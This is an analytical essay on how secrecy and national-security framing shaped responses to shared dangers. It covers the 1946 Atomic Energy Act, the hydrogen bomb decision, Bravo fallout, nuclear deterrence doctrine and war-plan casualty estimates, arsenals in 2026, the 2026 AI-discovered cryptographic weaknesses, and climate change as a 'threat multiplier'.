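Congress wrote this kind of secrecy into law in the summer of 1946, while diplomats at the United Nations were discussing the Baruch Plan. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the American nuclear programme from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and it continued the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of the Manhattan Project.

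The new category, restricted data, covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power with it. The only exception was information that the Commission decided it could publish without harming "the common defense and security". Under most secrecy rules, an official has to decide that something is secret, but restricted data was secret by default, even if a physicist with no government job had worked it out alone. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

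Anyone who disclosed restricted data to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Contractors could not show the data to anyone until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had approved their access.

Congress also told the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", but only because scientific progress depended on it. Helping citizens judge atomic policy became a stated reason only in August 1954, when Congress rewrote the law and added "public understanding". When deciding whether to release information, the Commission had to consider whether publishing it would harm national defence, but did not have to consider whether keeping it secret would harm anyone.

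Rivalry with Moscow explains only some of this secrecy. Until enforceable international safeguards existed, Congress barred the Atomic Energy Commission from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Fear of the Soviet Union may still have played a part. Investigators had just exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, which showed that secrets shared with an ally could leak to an enemy.

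### Who took part in the hydrogen bomb decision

Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, less than four weeks after it happened. He did not mention the hydrogen bomb, which American physicists had been studying since 1942 and which some of his government's own advisers would soon call a danger to humanity.

While the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, the hydrogen bomb was a distant research project. After the Soviet test, officials asked whether the country could risk being second to build one. In early October, Lewis Strauss urged the other members of the Atomic Energy Commission to respond to the Soviet bomb with a much more powerful one. The debate that followed took place almost entirely among people with security clearances.

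| Participants | Position |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, eight members present | All against an all-out effort |
| The five atomic energy commissioners | Three against building the bomb, two in favour |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | In favour of finding out whether it could work |
| Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee | Strongly in favour |
| Truman's special committee: Dean Acheson (State), Louis Johnson (Defense), David Lilienthal (Atomic Energy Commission) | Recommended going ahead, Lilienthal with misgivings |

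The strongest objections on humanity's behalf came from a committee that Congress had set up to advise on "scientific and technical matters", a legal duty quoted in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952). In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the committee whether the country was making enough progress in "assuring the common defense and security". The committee listed seven outsiders it met before answering: a diplomat, a member of the Commission's intelligence staff and five representatives of the military establishment.

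### What the scientists wrote, and what they wanted to publish

The committee believed that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. Its power would have no inherent limit because its makers could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

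The six members of the majority wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage. They feared that the radioactivity from even a few very large bombs might have global effects, and that the bomb could become "a weapon of genocide". Their national reason was that owning such a weapon would turn world opinion against the United States. They answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one by saying that American work on the bomb would not deter it from trying. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would succeed within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb six years later, in November 1955.

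Fermi and Rabi, the minority, compared the bomb's effects to "very great natural catastrophes" and thought it ethically wrong to start developing the weapon. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, while Fermi and Rabi made renunciation depend on the Soviet response to their proposed pledge.

Both groups wanted the government to tell the public. The full committee recommended declassifying enough for a statement of policy, and it separated the facts citizens needed from those a bomb designer could use. The statement could name deuterium, a form of hydrogen, as the main source of energy and describe the destruction the weapon would cause. It could also explain that the weapon had no known peaceful use and that nobody could explore it without building and testing it. It did not need to discuss how to ignite the bomb or the role of tritium, another form of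 hydrogen.

This proposal is the best evidence that national defence did not require so much secrecy. But Moscow would have learned from a public statement that American scientists thought the bomb was probably feasible, which might have encouraged a Soviet programme. The secret was less valuable than officials knew, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence early American ideas for the weapon.

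Secrecy also made the scientists' warning harder to check. The majority was "alarmed" about global radioactivity but did not estimate how much harm a given number of bombs would do. Open research might have confirmed the fear or shown it to be exaggerated, and either result would have improved the decision.

### What the public knew when Truman decided

Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who wanted more secrecy, made the first public disclosure. On 1 November 1949 he complained on television about scientists who talked too much, and revealed that the United States was working on a bomb up to a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Newspapers took up the story later that month. By January, Americans who followed the news knew that the weapon was under consideration, but not that the government's scientific advisers had opposed an all-out effort to build it, or why.

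Meanwhile, scientists outside government were debating the older question of international control. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) for 30 November reported several suggestions for changing American policy. Members at Brookhaven, a nuclear research laboratory, argued in a draft that American negotiators were wrong to present their plan as take-it-or-leave-it.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met his special committee for a few minutes and approved further work on the hydrogen bomb. He had already received the objections, which the Atomic Energy Commission had passed on from its advisers in November. The person whose consent mattered most had therefore received the argument that the bomb threatened humanity, but secrecy kept it from those who might have pressed him to take it seriously.

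Public pressure favored building the bomb. Lilienthal, who tried to argue against the decision at the meeting, wrote in his journal that Truman said so much talk in Congress and elsewhere had left him little choice but to go ahead. People had learned from the leak that a bigger bomb was possible and that the Soviet Union might get it, but they had not heard the case against building it. A fuller debate might have ended the same way, since many Americans were frightened by the Soviet test and the bomb had powerful supporters in Congress, but its opponents never had the chance to try to persuade the public. The government kept their report secret until 1974, although the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance made its main conclusions public.

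### Fallout from the Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and scattered radioactive coral over thousands of square miles. Ten days later the Atomic Energy Commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had received some radiation, but that nobody had burns and all were well.

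That account was soon discredited. On 16 March a Japanese newspaper reported that a tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had come home with radiation sickness among its crew of 23. The boat had been outside the area that the United States had closed to shipping. Its radio operator died in September.

Secrecy failed because scientists could analyse the fallout. Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in the ash on the boat, which helped physicists outside the American programme work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium. The same ash revealed both a danger to the public and a secret of the weapon's design. The General Advisory Committee had sensibly distinguished between the two in 1949, but a government cannot always keep them apart.

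A worldwide debate followed. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The following February the Commission acknowledged in a report that Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell and scientists including Albert Einstein warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The advisers had secretly warned about global radioactivity more than five years earlier.

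Public debate helped change policy. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they could still test underground, and the American stockpile grew until 1967, when it passed 31,000 warheads. Public pressure worked best against fallout, which reached people's food in peacetime and which governments could reduce without giving up any weapons.

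### Whether secrecy makes the difference

Secrecy can weaken the case for humanity, but it does not determine whether governments show restraint. Open debate is not enough to produce restraint. The American government published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in 1946, and people could read the full plan while the negotiations failed. Scientists have debated climate change in public for decades without bringing about a sufficient response. Restraint does not always require openness, either. Richard Nixon's government reviewed its biological weapons programme in classified meetings before he renounced the weapons in 1969.

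Officials also keep secrets that have little to do with a rival. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum ordered staff to classify documents on medical experiments with human subjects if their release might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the spring of 1950 the Commission made *Scientific American* cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroy 3,000 printed copies, officially to keep information from the Soviet Union. Bethe maintained that the information was already public, in which case the Soviet Union could have learned little from the article.

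Still, some information does help attackers. A working bomb design can save a rival years of experiments, and even a general warning can do harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close associate of Osama bin Laden, wrote in 1999 that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily someone could make them. These risks are a reason to withhold methods, and occasionally even warnings, but that reason gets weaker as the information spreads. They are also a poor reason to hide a danger that only governments can create, since the governments concerned usually know about it already.

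### The cryptographic findings of 2026

A recent case shows the early steps of the mechanism. It concerns a possible failure of the cryptography that protects the internet, which could expose bank accounts and state secrets but would not threaten human survival.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both plan to move their systems to those standards in the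 first half of 2027.

The strongest argument for what the companies did is that they could publish the remedy without publishing the flaw. Someone running a website needs to know which standard to adopt, but not how to break the old one. Anthropic had been more open in July, when less was at stake. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

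Rivalry was one reason for secrecy. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that the Trump administration and the AI companies began in the summer. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A joint statement on 2 December by the NSA (the American agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own) and two other offices presented American leadership in AI as essential to the country's digital security. But the statement named cybercriminals as well as foreign adversaries, and researchers commonly withhold details of an unrepaired flaw even when no rival state is involved.

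Access may narrow further. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. But Soghoian (2026), citing Reuters in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has already shut the research down and wants a "first look" at any later findings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the rules under consideration include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. That would resemble the 1946 system, except that private companies made these discoveries and no law made them secret from the start.

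Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that the silence has already done damage. Academic cryptographers who know the details have, as Soghoian understands it, promised not to reveal them, and they risk losing access if they speak. Everyone else has to work from hints. One engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Soghoian worries most that frightened organizations will break important systems by replacing their encryption too quickly.

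Outsiders cannot check the agency's motives either. The NSA might have known about the weaknesses before the companies did and used them to read foreign messages. Secrecy would then have protected its own operations while leaving everyone who relied on the encryption exposed. Soghoian raises this possibility but notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether it is true. VandeHei, who thinks the government handled the matter well, adds that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models without saying why publicly. This resembles the situation in 1949 more than the encryption flaws do, because the public cannot tell which dangers officials considered or what they decided to accept. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects AI built for national security to be accountable to the state, whereas commercial AI is accountable to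 regulators and public opinion.

Secrecy about a mathematical weakness can last only until someone else finds it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The case for withholding the methods should also weaken as organizations replace the vulnerable encryption, although messages already intercepted will remain exposed. If the companies and the government still refuse to explain the findings once most systems have switched, protecting users will be a much less convincing reason.

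## How deterrence doctrine made mutual annihilation a national strategy

Governments also kept their plans for nuclear weapons secret. The United States has never released a full war plan, as Burr (2007) notes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, so historians work from briefings, internal histories and casualty estimates. In these documents, American officials estimated the deaths year after year and used the estimates for deterrence, so their focus on a rival does not seem to have made them overlook the danger to humanity.

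Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would not accept. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence needs the danger of nuclear war, because its threat works only if war would be a catastrophe. This differs from neglecting a shared danger, which a government may do because it distrusts a rival or fears that the rival will gain more.

### From averting war to massive retaliation

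In 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that the military establishment had existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". No defence could save a city from every bomber, so safety had to come from the attacker's fear of retaliation. Brodie also saw that the size of a country's arsenal would soon matter much less. If 2,000 bombs could destroy a country's economy, a state with 6,000 would have little advantage over a rival with 2,000.

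If Brodie was right, the same policy would protect both the nation and humanity, because governments would have no reason to start a war that nobody could win. But the diplomats of 1946 were trying to take atomic bombs out of national control, and Brodie's approach required governments to keep them and guard them against surprise attack.

President Eisenhower's government relied much more on the threat of nuclear war. In January 1954 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would depend on its capacity to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing". Under this policy, known as massive retaliation, a conventional attack on an ally could bring a nuclear response. Using the horror of nuclear war as leverage was cheaper than matching the Soviet army.

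In 1956 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bomber force, listed the targets for carrying out the deterrent threat. Its 800-page study covered thousands of sites from East Berlin to Beijing, according to Fox News' *Declassified Cold War files reveal America's extensive nuclear target list*. Common Dreams' *Declassified Cold War Files Show Disturbing Nuclear Targeting of Population Centers* (2015) reports that one category of target was "population".

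### Deaths as a planning quantity

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group that few people in government knew existed, told the president each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarizes the subcommittee's reports, including the three below.

| Report | Imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side | Judgement |
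|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China after 30 days | "Balance of strength" favours the United States |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union | Soviet Union suffers more |
| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 million at once | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China after a month | Partly still secret |

The analysts knew that war would devastate both countries, but their task was to compare them, so they could report 50 million American deaths and still find the United States ahead. In the 1957 study, they imagined an American attack on military targets and called the additional damage from blast and heat a "bonus".

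After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower said it would be wrong to require the "100 per cent pulverization" of the Soviet Union, because there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. The question then became how much destruction was enough, and he asked whether targeting military sites or a mixture of military sites and cities would deter Moscow best. The resulting study recommended the mixture and led to the first integrated war plan.

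### The first integrated war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, combined the nuclear plans of the American armed services. It had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its 16 options depended on how much warning there was, and ranged from launching the forces on alert immediately to launching everything after 28 hours. In September 1961 a briefer told President Kennedy that the plan provided for the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, 1961).

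That June, during the Berlin crisis, the Joint Chiefs had estimated the war plan's death toll in reply to questions from Dean Acheson, whose committee had sponsored the plan for international control fifteen years earlier. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Chiefs estimated that an attack by the full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defences. They estimated that the alert force alone would kill about 80 million Soviet citizens.

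China had no nuclear weapons in 1961. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended a briefing on the plan, recalled that General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to killing the Chinese in a war that might not be theirs. The estimate also left out everyone downwind. Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon consultant, later wrote that the Joint Chiefs expected about 600 million deaths in total once they included allied and neutral countries. Neither figure included deaths from nuclear winter, which scientists did not describe until 1983.

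Some officials did worry about people outside the target countries. Burr reports that the expected radiation exceeded limits the Joint Chiefs had set. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and senior army and navy officers called the plan excessive, partly because fallout would reach friendly peoples and American troops. General Thomas Power, who directed the target planners, was not persuaded. The critics treated the danger to bystanders as a constraint on the plan. They wanted a less destructive way to fight the war and did not debate whether the weapons threatened human survival.

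### McNamara's standard

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, disliked the plan's lack of choice. The next version, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and had five main options, including two for striking first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. Planners could now spare cities at the start and hold weapons in reserve to threaten them later, using their residents as hostages for bargaining. The plan still called for "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities, and it assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. The planners doubted that selective war would work, because the Soviets might not cooperate and the communications needed to control the war would probably not survive.

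By the mid-1960s McNamara was stressing a different standard, assured destruction, which required the United States to have enough weapons to destroy a specified share of Soviet society even after a surprise attack. In 1965 he set that share at a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population, or roughly 50 to 60 million people, and half of industry.

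These percentages came largely from the point at which extra weapons stopped adding much damage. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, reproduce the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 77% |

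Using 800 warheads instead of 400 would kill another 22 million people but destroy only another 1 percent of Soviet industry. McNamara used this result to resist the armed services' requests for more missiles. The assured destruction standard did some good in this respect, but it also defined a sufficient arsenal as one that could kill tens of millions of people. It mainly governed the size of the arsenal, while SIOP-63 continued to shape the actual war plans until the mid-1970s.

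The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which had earlier projected a winner in a nuclear war, concluded in 1963 that neither side could avoid very severe damage, even if the United States struck first. If that was right, Moscow had little reason to believe an American threat to start such a war over Berlin.

### Making an unbelievable threat believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known explanation of how a government can deter an enemy when a threat to commit suicide isn't credible. It can credibly take a step that might lead to disaster through accident, panic or loss of control, even if neither side chooses war. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The two sides compete in taking risks, and the side less willing to go on gives way.

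Suppose a disputed city is worth 10 to each of two rivals, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat to lose 1,000 to keep 10. But a government might well order a troop movement that creates a 0.5 percent chance of war, because the expected loss is only 5. If the rival thinks that pressing on would raise the chance of war to 2 percent, it expects to lose 20 in pursuit of 10 and should back down. Either side would accept at most a 1 percent risk of war (10/1,000) for the city.

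The 1,000 covers only a country's own losses. If one leader also cares about the rest of humanity and puts the total loss at 10,000, the most risk that leader will accept falls to 0.1 percent. A rival who knows this can win by pushing the risk slightly higher. Schelling's competition therefore penalizes whichever side takes the danger to humanity more seriously, or at least admits to it. This gives leaders a reason not to raise that danger in a crisis, even if they privately believe in it. Schelling also worked on arms control, which can reduce the risk of a war that neither side intends, but the bargaining threat he described would no longer work if that risk disappeared entirely.

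Military planners preferred to make nuclear war more controllable. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, which became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A 1980 directive under Jimmy Carter put more emphasis on targeting Soviet forces and leaders. Destroying enemy missiles before launch would also save American lives, an aim known as damage limitation. A rival cannot easily distinguish damage limitation from preparation for a first strike, even though it sounds more humane than assured destruction. In these plans, planners mostly left out the danger to humanity because they assumed that leaders could stop a nuclear war before it became all-out.

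### Soviet doctrine

Under Stalin, the idea that nuclear war threatened all of humanity had gained almost no acceptance in Moscow. It gained some for a few weeks in 1954. On 12 March, shortly after the Bravo test, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and three colleagues then drafted an article warning that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The historian David Holloway describes both episodes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Nikita Khrushchev and Molotov attacked Malenkov's statement, and by late April Malenkov was saying instead that war would destroy capitalism. The leadership did not publish the article.

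Malenkov's critics were also competing with him for power, so rivalry with America explains only part of his retreat. But his new position suited a military that intended to win. *Military Strategy* (1962), a Soviet textbook edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, held that a world war would be nuclear and that socialism would survive it.

Soviet generals interviewed after the Cold War said that they had consistently feared an American first strike and so wanted the option of striking first. Burr observes that knowing the American plans would not have reassured them, because those plans also included a pre-emptive option. As in the security dilemma, each side's precautions confirmed the other's fears, but now a false warning could have started a nuclear war.

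Leonid Brezhnev and John F. Kennedy both kept relying on deterrence, though the likely deaths troubled them. General Andrian Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which staff officers told Brezhnev that an American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Asked to launch three missiles with dummy warheads, Brezhnev trembled and wanted to know whether it was really only an exercise. After his 1961 briefing on similar figures, Kennedy reportedly said, "And we call ourselves the human race."

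The United States and the Soviet Union did accept limits on their nuclear rivalry. In 1972 they agreed to restrict missile defences, which left their own populations exposed to retaliation. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. The largest cuts came as the rivalry ended, as would be expected if distrust had been holding them back, but Washington and Moscow kept the doctrine of deterrence and enough weapons to carry it out.

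### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

SIPRI (2026) reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* that about 12,187 nuclear warheads existed in January 2026. Of these, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year, though part of that increase comes from their revised figures for Russia.

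No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals since New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his government called for a new agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months during talks. After the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described Russia and the United States as living without arms control.

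China has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Most Chinese warheads are still in storage, though Kristensen and Korda think up to 34 may be with operational forces. They read the changes as an effort to ensure that China could retaliate after an attack. American advocates of a larger arsenal cite the same changes as a reason to deploy more warheads. The Trump administration is also planning a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. If it worked, it would threaten China's ability to retaliate and give Beijing a reason to build more warheads.

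On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Nuclear risk is the last of the declaration's four points, after UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration still expresses concern about nuclear war, but so far that concern has not changed which weapons any of the three countries is building.

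China rejects three-way cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country. The Arms Control Association proposes that the five long-established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces, which would make everyone somewhat safer but keep China in third place. Sears's theory would predict China's reluctance, since it is a rising power.

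### Why critics think the doctrine defeats itself

In a 1961 essay quoted by Lewis-Jones, even Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, complained that people still treated nuclear death as only "a quantitative extension" of earlier mass destruction. A soldier's death can have meaning because the country he dies for will live on and remember his sacrifice. Morgenthau thought a war that destroyed civilization would take away that meaning, because it would leave nothing to save and nobody to remember. The planners made this mistake in their tables by presenting the end of a society as a larger number in the same column.

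Governments keep a doctrine that could destroy the state it is meant to protect, Lewis-Jones argues, because they are seeking "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. Nuclear weapons and a familiar enemy help to provide it. NATO, for example, says it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. On this account, disarmament feels threatening even where it would make a state physically safer, because the state would lose part of its identity.

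Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* adds that deterrence now operates as a securitization without anyone having to argue for it. Crews stand ready to launch every day, and this extraordinary measure has become normal. Anyone who wants to abolish it, however, has to make the case from the beginning and risks being called utopian.

The argument about identity explains some things that rivalry does not, such as why Britain and France kept their weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. It is less convincing when it concludes that survival cannot be the motive for deterrence because deterrence endangers survival. A government may think deterrence dangerous and still believe that facing an armed rival without it would be worse. The influence of identity also seems to weaken when circumstances change. South Africa built six nuclear weapons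 and dismantled them around 1990, as its regional wars and its system of white rule were ending. Identity probably helps explain why states keep their arsenals, but it is hard to show that it matters more than fear.

### What the peace since 1945 can show

Defenders of deterrence say it already serves humanity. Winston Churchill told Parliament in 1955 that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror". Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, which maps the debate, describes their central idea as the claim that well-designed nuclear forces make starting a war suicidal and therefore very unlikely. If they are right, treating nuclear weapons as a matter of national security produced the result that treating them as a threat to humanity called for. Many who accept this still want arms control, because accidents, haste or irrational leaders could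 cause deterrence to fail.

The only major war between great powers since 1945 was in Korea, where American and Chinese forces fought before China had the bomb. Before 1914, the European great powers had gone 43 years without fighting one another. If such wars broke out at random about once every 40 years, 81 years would pass without one about 13 percent of the time. The long peace therefore suggests that something changed, but nuclear weapons were not the only change. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter another.

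Behaviour in crises is better evidence. Kennedy and Khrushchev both retreated over Cuba in 1962, and their fear of nuclear war is well documented. Yet SIOP-63 was in force, and neither leader controlled everything his forces did. Lewis-Jones cites Benoît Pelopidas, who attributes the avoidance of nuclear war partly to luck. Fear also does not prevent all fighting. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, although both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

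Even if deterrence makes war less likely, it makes the war that might still happen much worse. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the chance of another world war would be 2 percent a year, and that it would kill 70 million people, about as many as World War II did. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could cause a famine that kills more than 5 billion people, about 70 times as many. To save lives on average, deterrence would have to reduce the yearly chance of war about 70-fold, to less than 0.03 percent.

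The record since 1945 is not enough to establish that deterrence has passed this test. If the yearly risk of war were 0.03 percent, the chance of 81 years without one would be 98 percent. If the risk were 1 percent, which is far too high to pass, the chance would still be 44 percent. The peace is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Other researchers expect less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, and if they are right, deterrence could be less reliable and still pass. The same arithmetic favours smaller arsenals, provided that the prospect of losing a few cities is frightening enough to prevent a war, as Brodie assumed in 1946.

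## Climate change and pandemics as national vulnerabilities

Governments use the danger of nuclear war to deter their rivals. Nobody has a comparable use for a hotter planet or a new respiratory virus, so officials who think in national terms see these threats as vulnerabilities to remove. They can reduce the threat itself, which also protects other countries, or shield only their own country and leave the threat in place.

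Neither climate change nor pandemics clearly threaten the survival of the human species. Severe warming could kill many people and make some places uninhabitable, but few climate scientists expect it to end humanity, and researchers disagree about whether it could cause civilization to collapse. The Biden administration's 2022 National Security Strategy went further, describing climate change as the greatest of all shared problems and "potentially existential", as quoted in the Washington Times' *All about Trump's revised National Security Strategy* (2025).

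COVID-19 fell far short of threatening human survival. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly one person in 500. An engineered pathogen might be far worse. Sears's ten episodes include no natural pandemic. Leaders who expect their country to survive a danger can neglect it even when they have little fear of a rival, so climate change and pandemics are a weaker test of his theory than atomic weapons.

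### Climate as a "threat multiplier"

In April 2007 CNA, a research organization that advises the US military, published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, the work of a dozen retired admirals and generals. They called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens existing causes of instability. Drought and floods reduce supplies of food and water, people leave in search of both, and weak governments lose control, which gives extremists an opportunity. The United States may then have to send aid or troops. The officers expected more failed states in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and more pressure on Europe and the United States to accept migrants.

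In this argument, the United States is what needs protecting, and warming threatens it by causing disorder in other countries. That makes warming a problem for the armed forces, which can strengthen bases, plan relief missions and help guard borders, but can do little about the world's emissions. The officers wanted to move "beyond the arguments of cause and effect". This probably helped them reach people who doubted that humans were warming the planet, but cutting emissions means dealing with the cause.

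The officers also urged the United States to help stabilize the climate, and noted that more efficient technology would reduce both emissions and dependence on foreign oil. The Pentagon's own language was narrower. In one passage, which researchers later used in an experiment, the Defense Department promised to "keep pace with a changing climate" and "minimize its impacts on our missions", but did not mention cutting emissions.

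Protecting bases is sensible. In 2018 Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, and rebuilding it will cost about $5 billion. But a government that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on reducing the hazard itself. If $1 million spent on cutting emissions prevented $5 million of damage worldwide, including $500,000 in the United States, while the same sum spent on a sea wall prevented $2 million of damage to an American base, a US government counting only its own losses would choose the sea wall.

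| Use of $1 million | Damage prevented in the United States | Damage prevented worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Sea wall | $2 million | $2 million |

An official whose goal is to protect the nation builds a sea wall instead of cutting emissions to protect humanity. Rivalry plays no part in this decision, so a national framing, like free-riding, can leave a shared danger in place even without distrust between countries.

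### How China entered American climate policy

In the American climate debate, China was seen mainly as an economic competitor. Some of the senators who opposed one-sided emissions cuts in 1997 were probably thinking of Chinese industry. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he complained that it would let China build hundreds of coal plants while America could not.

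Joe Biden's government cited competition with China as a reason to spend more on clean energy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was estimated at the time to provide about $370 billion for energy and climate programmes. It also denied tax credits to electric cars with Chinese battery parts, and in 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. The subsidies helped cut emissions, but the tariff kept cheap electric cars out of the country. The act is the best example of a national security framing increasing climate spending, though the framing won no Republican votes in Congress, and Congress repealed many of the subsidies in 2025.

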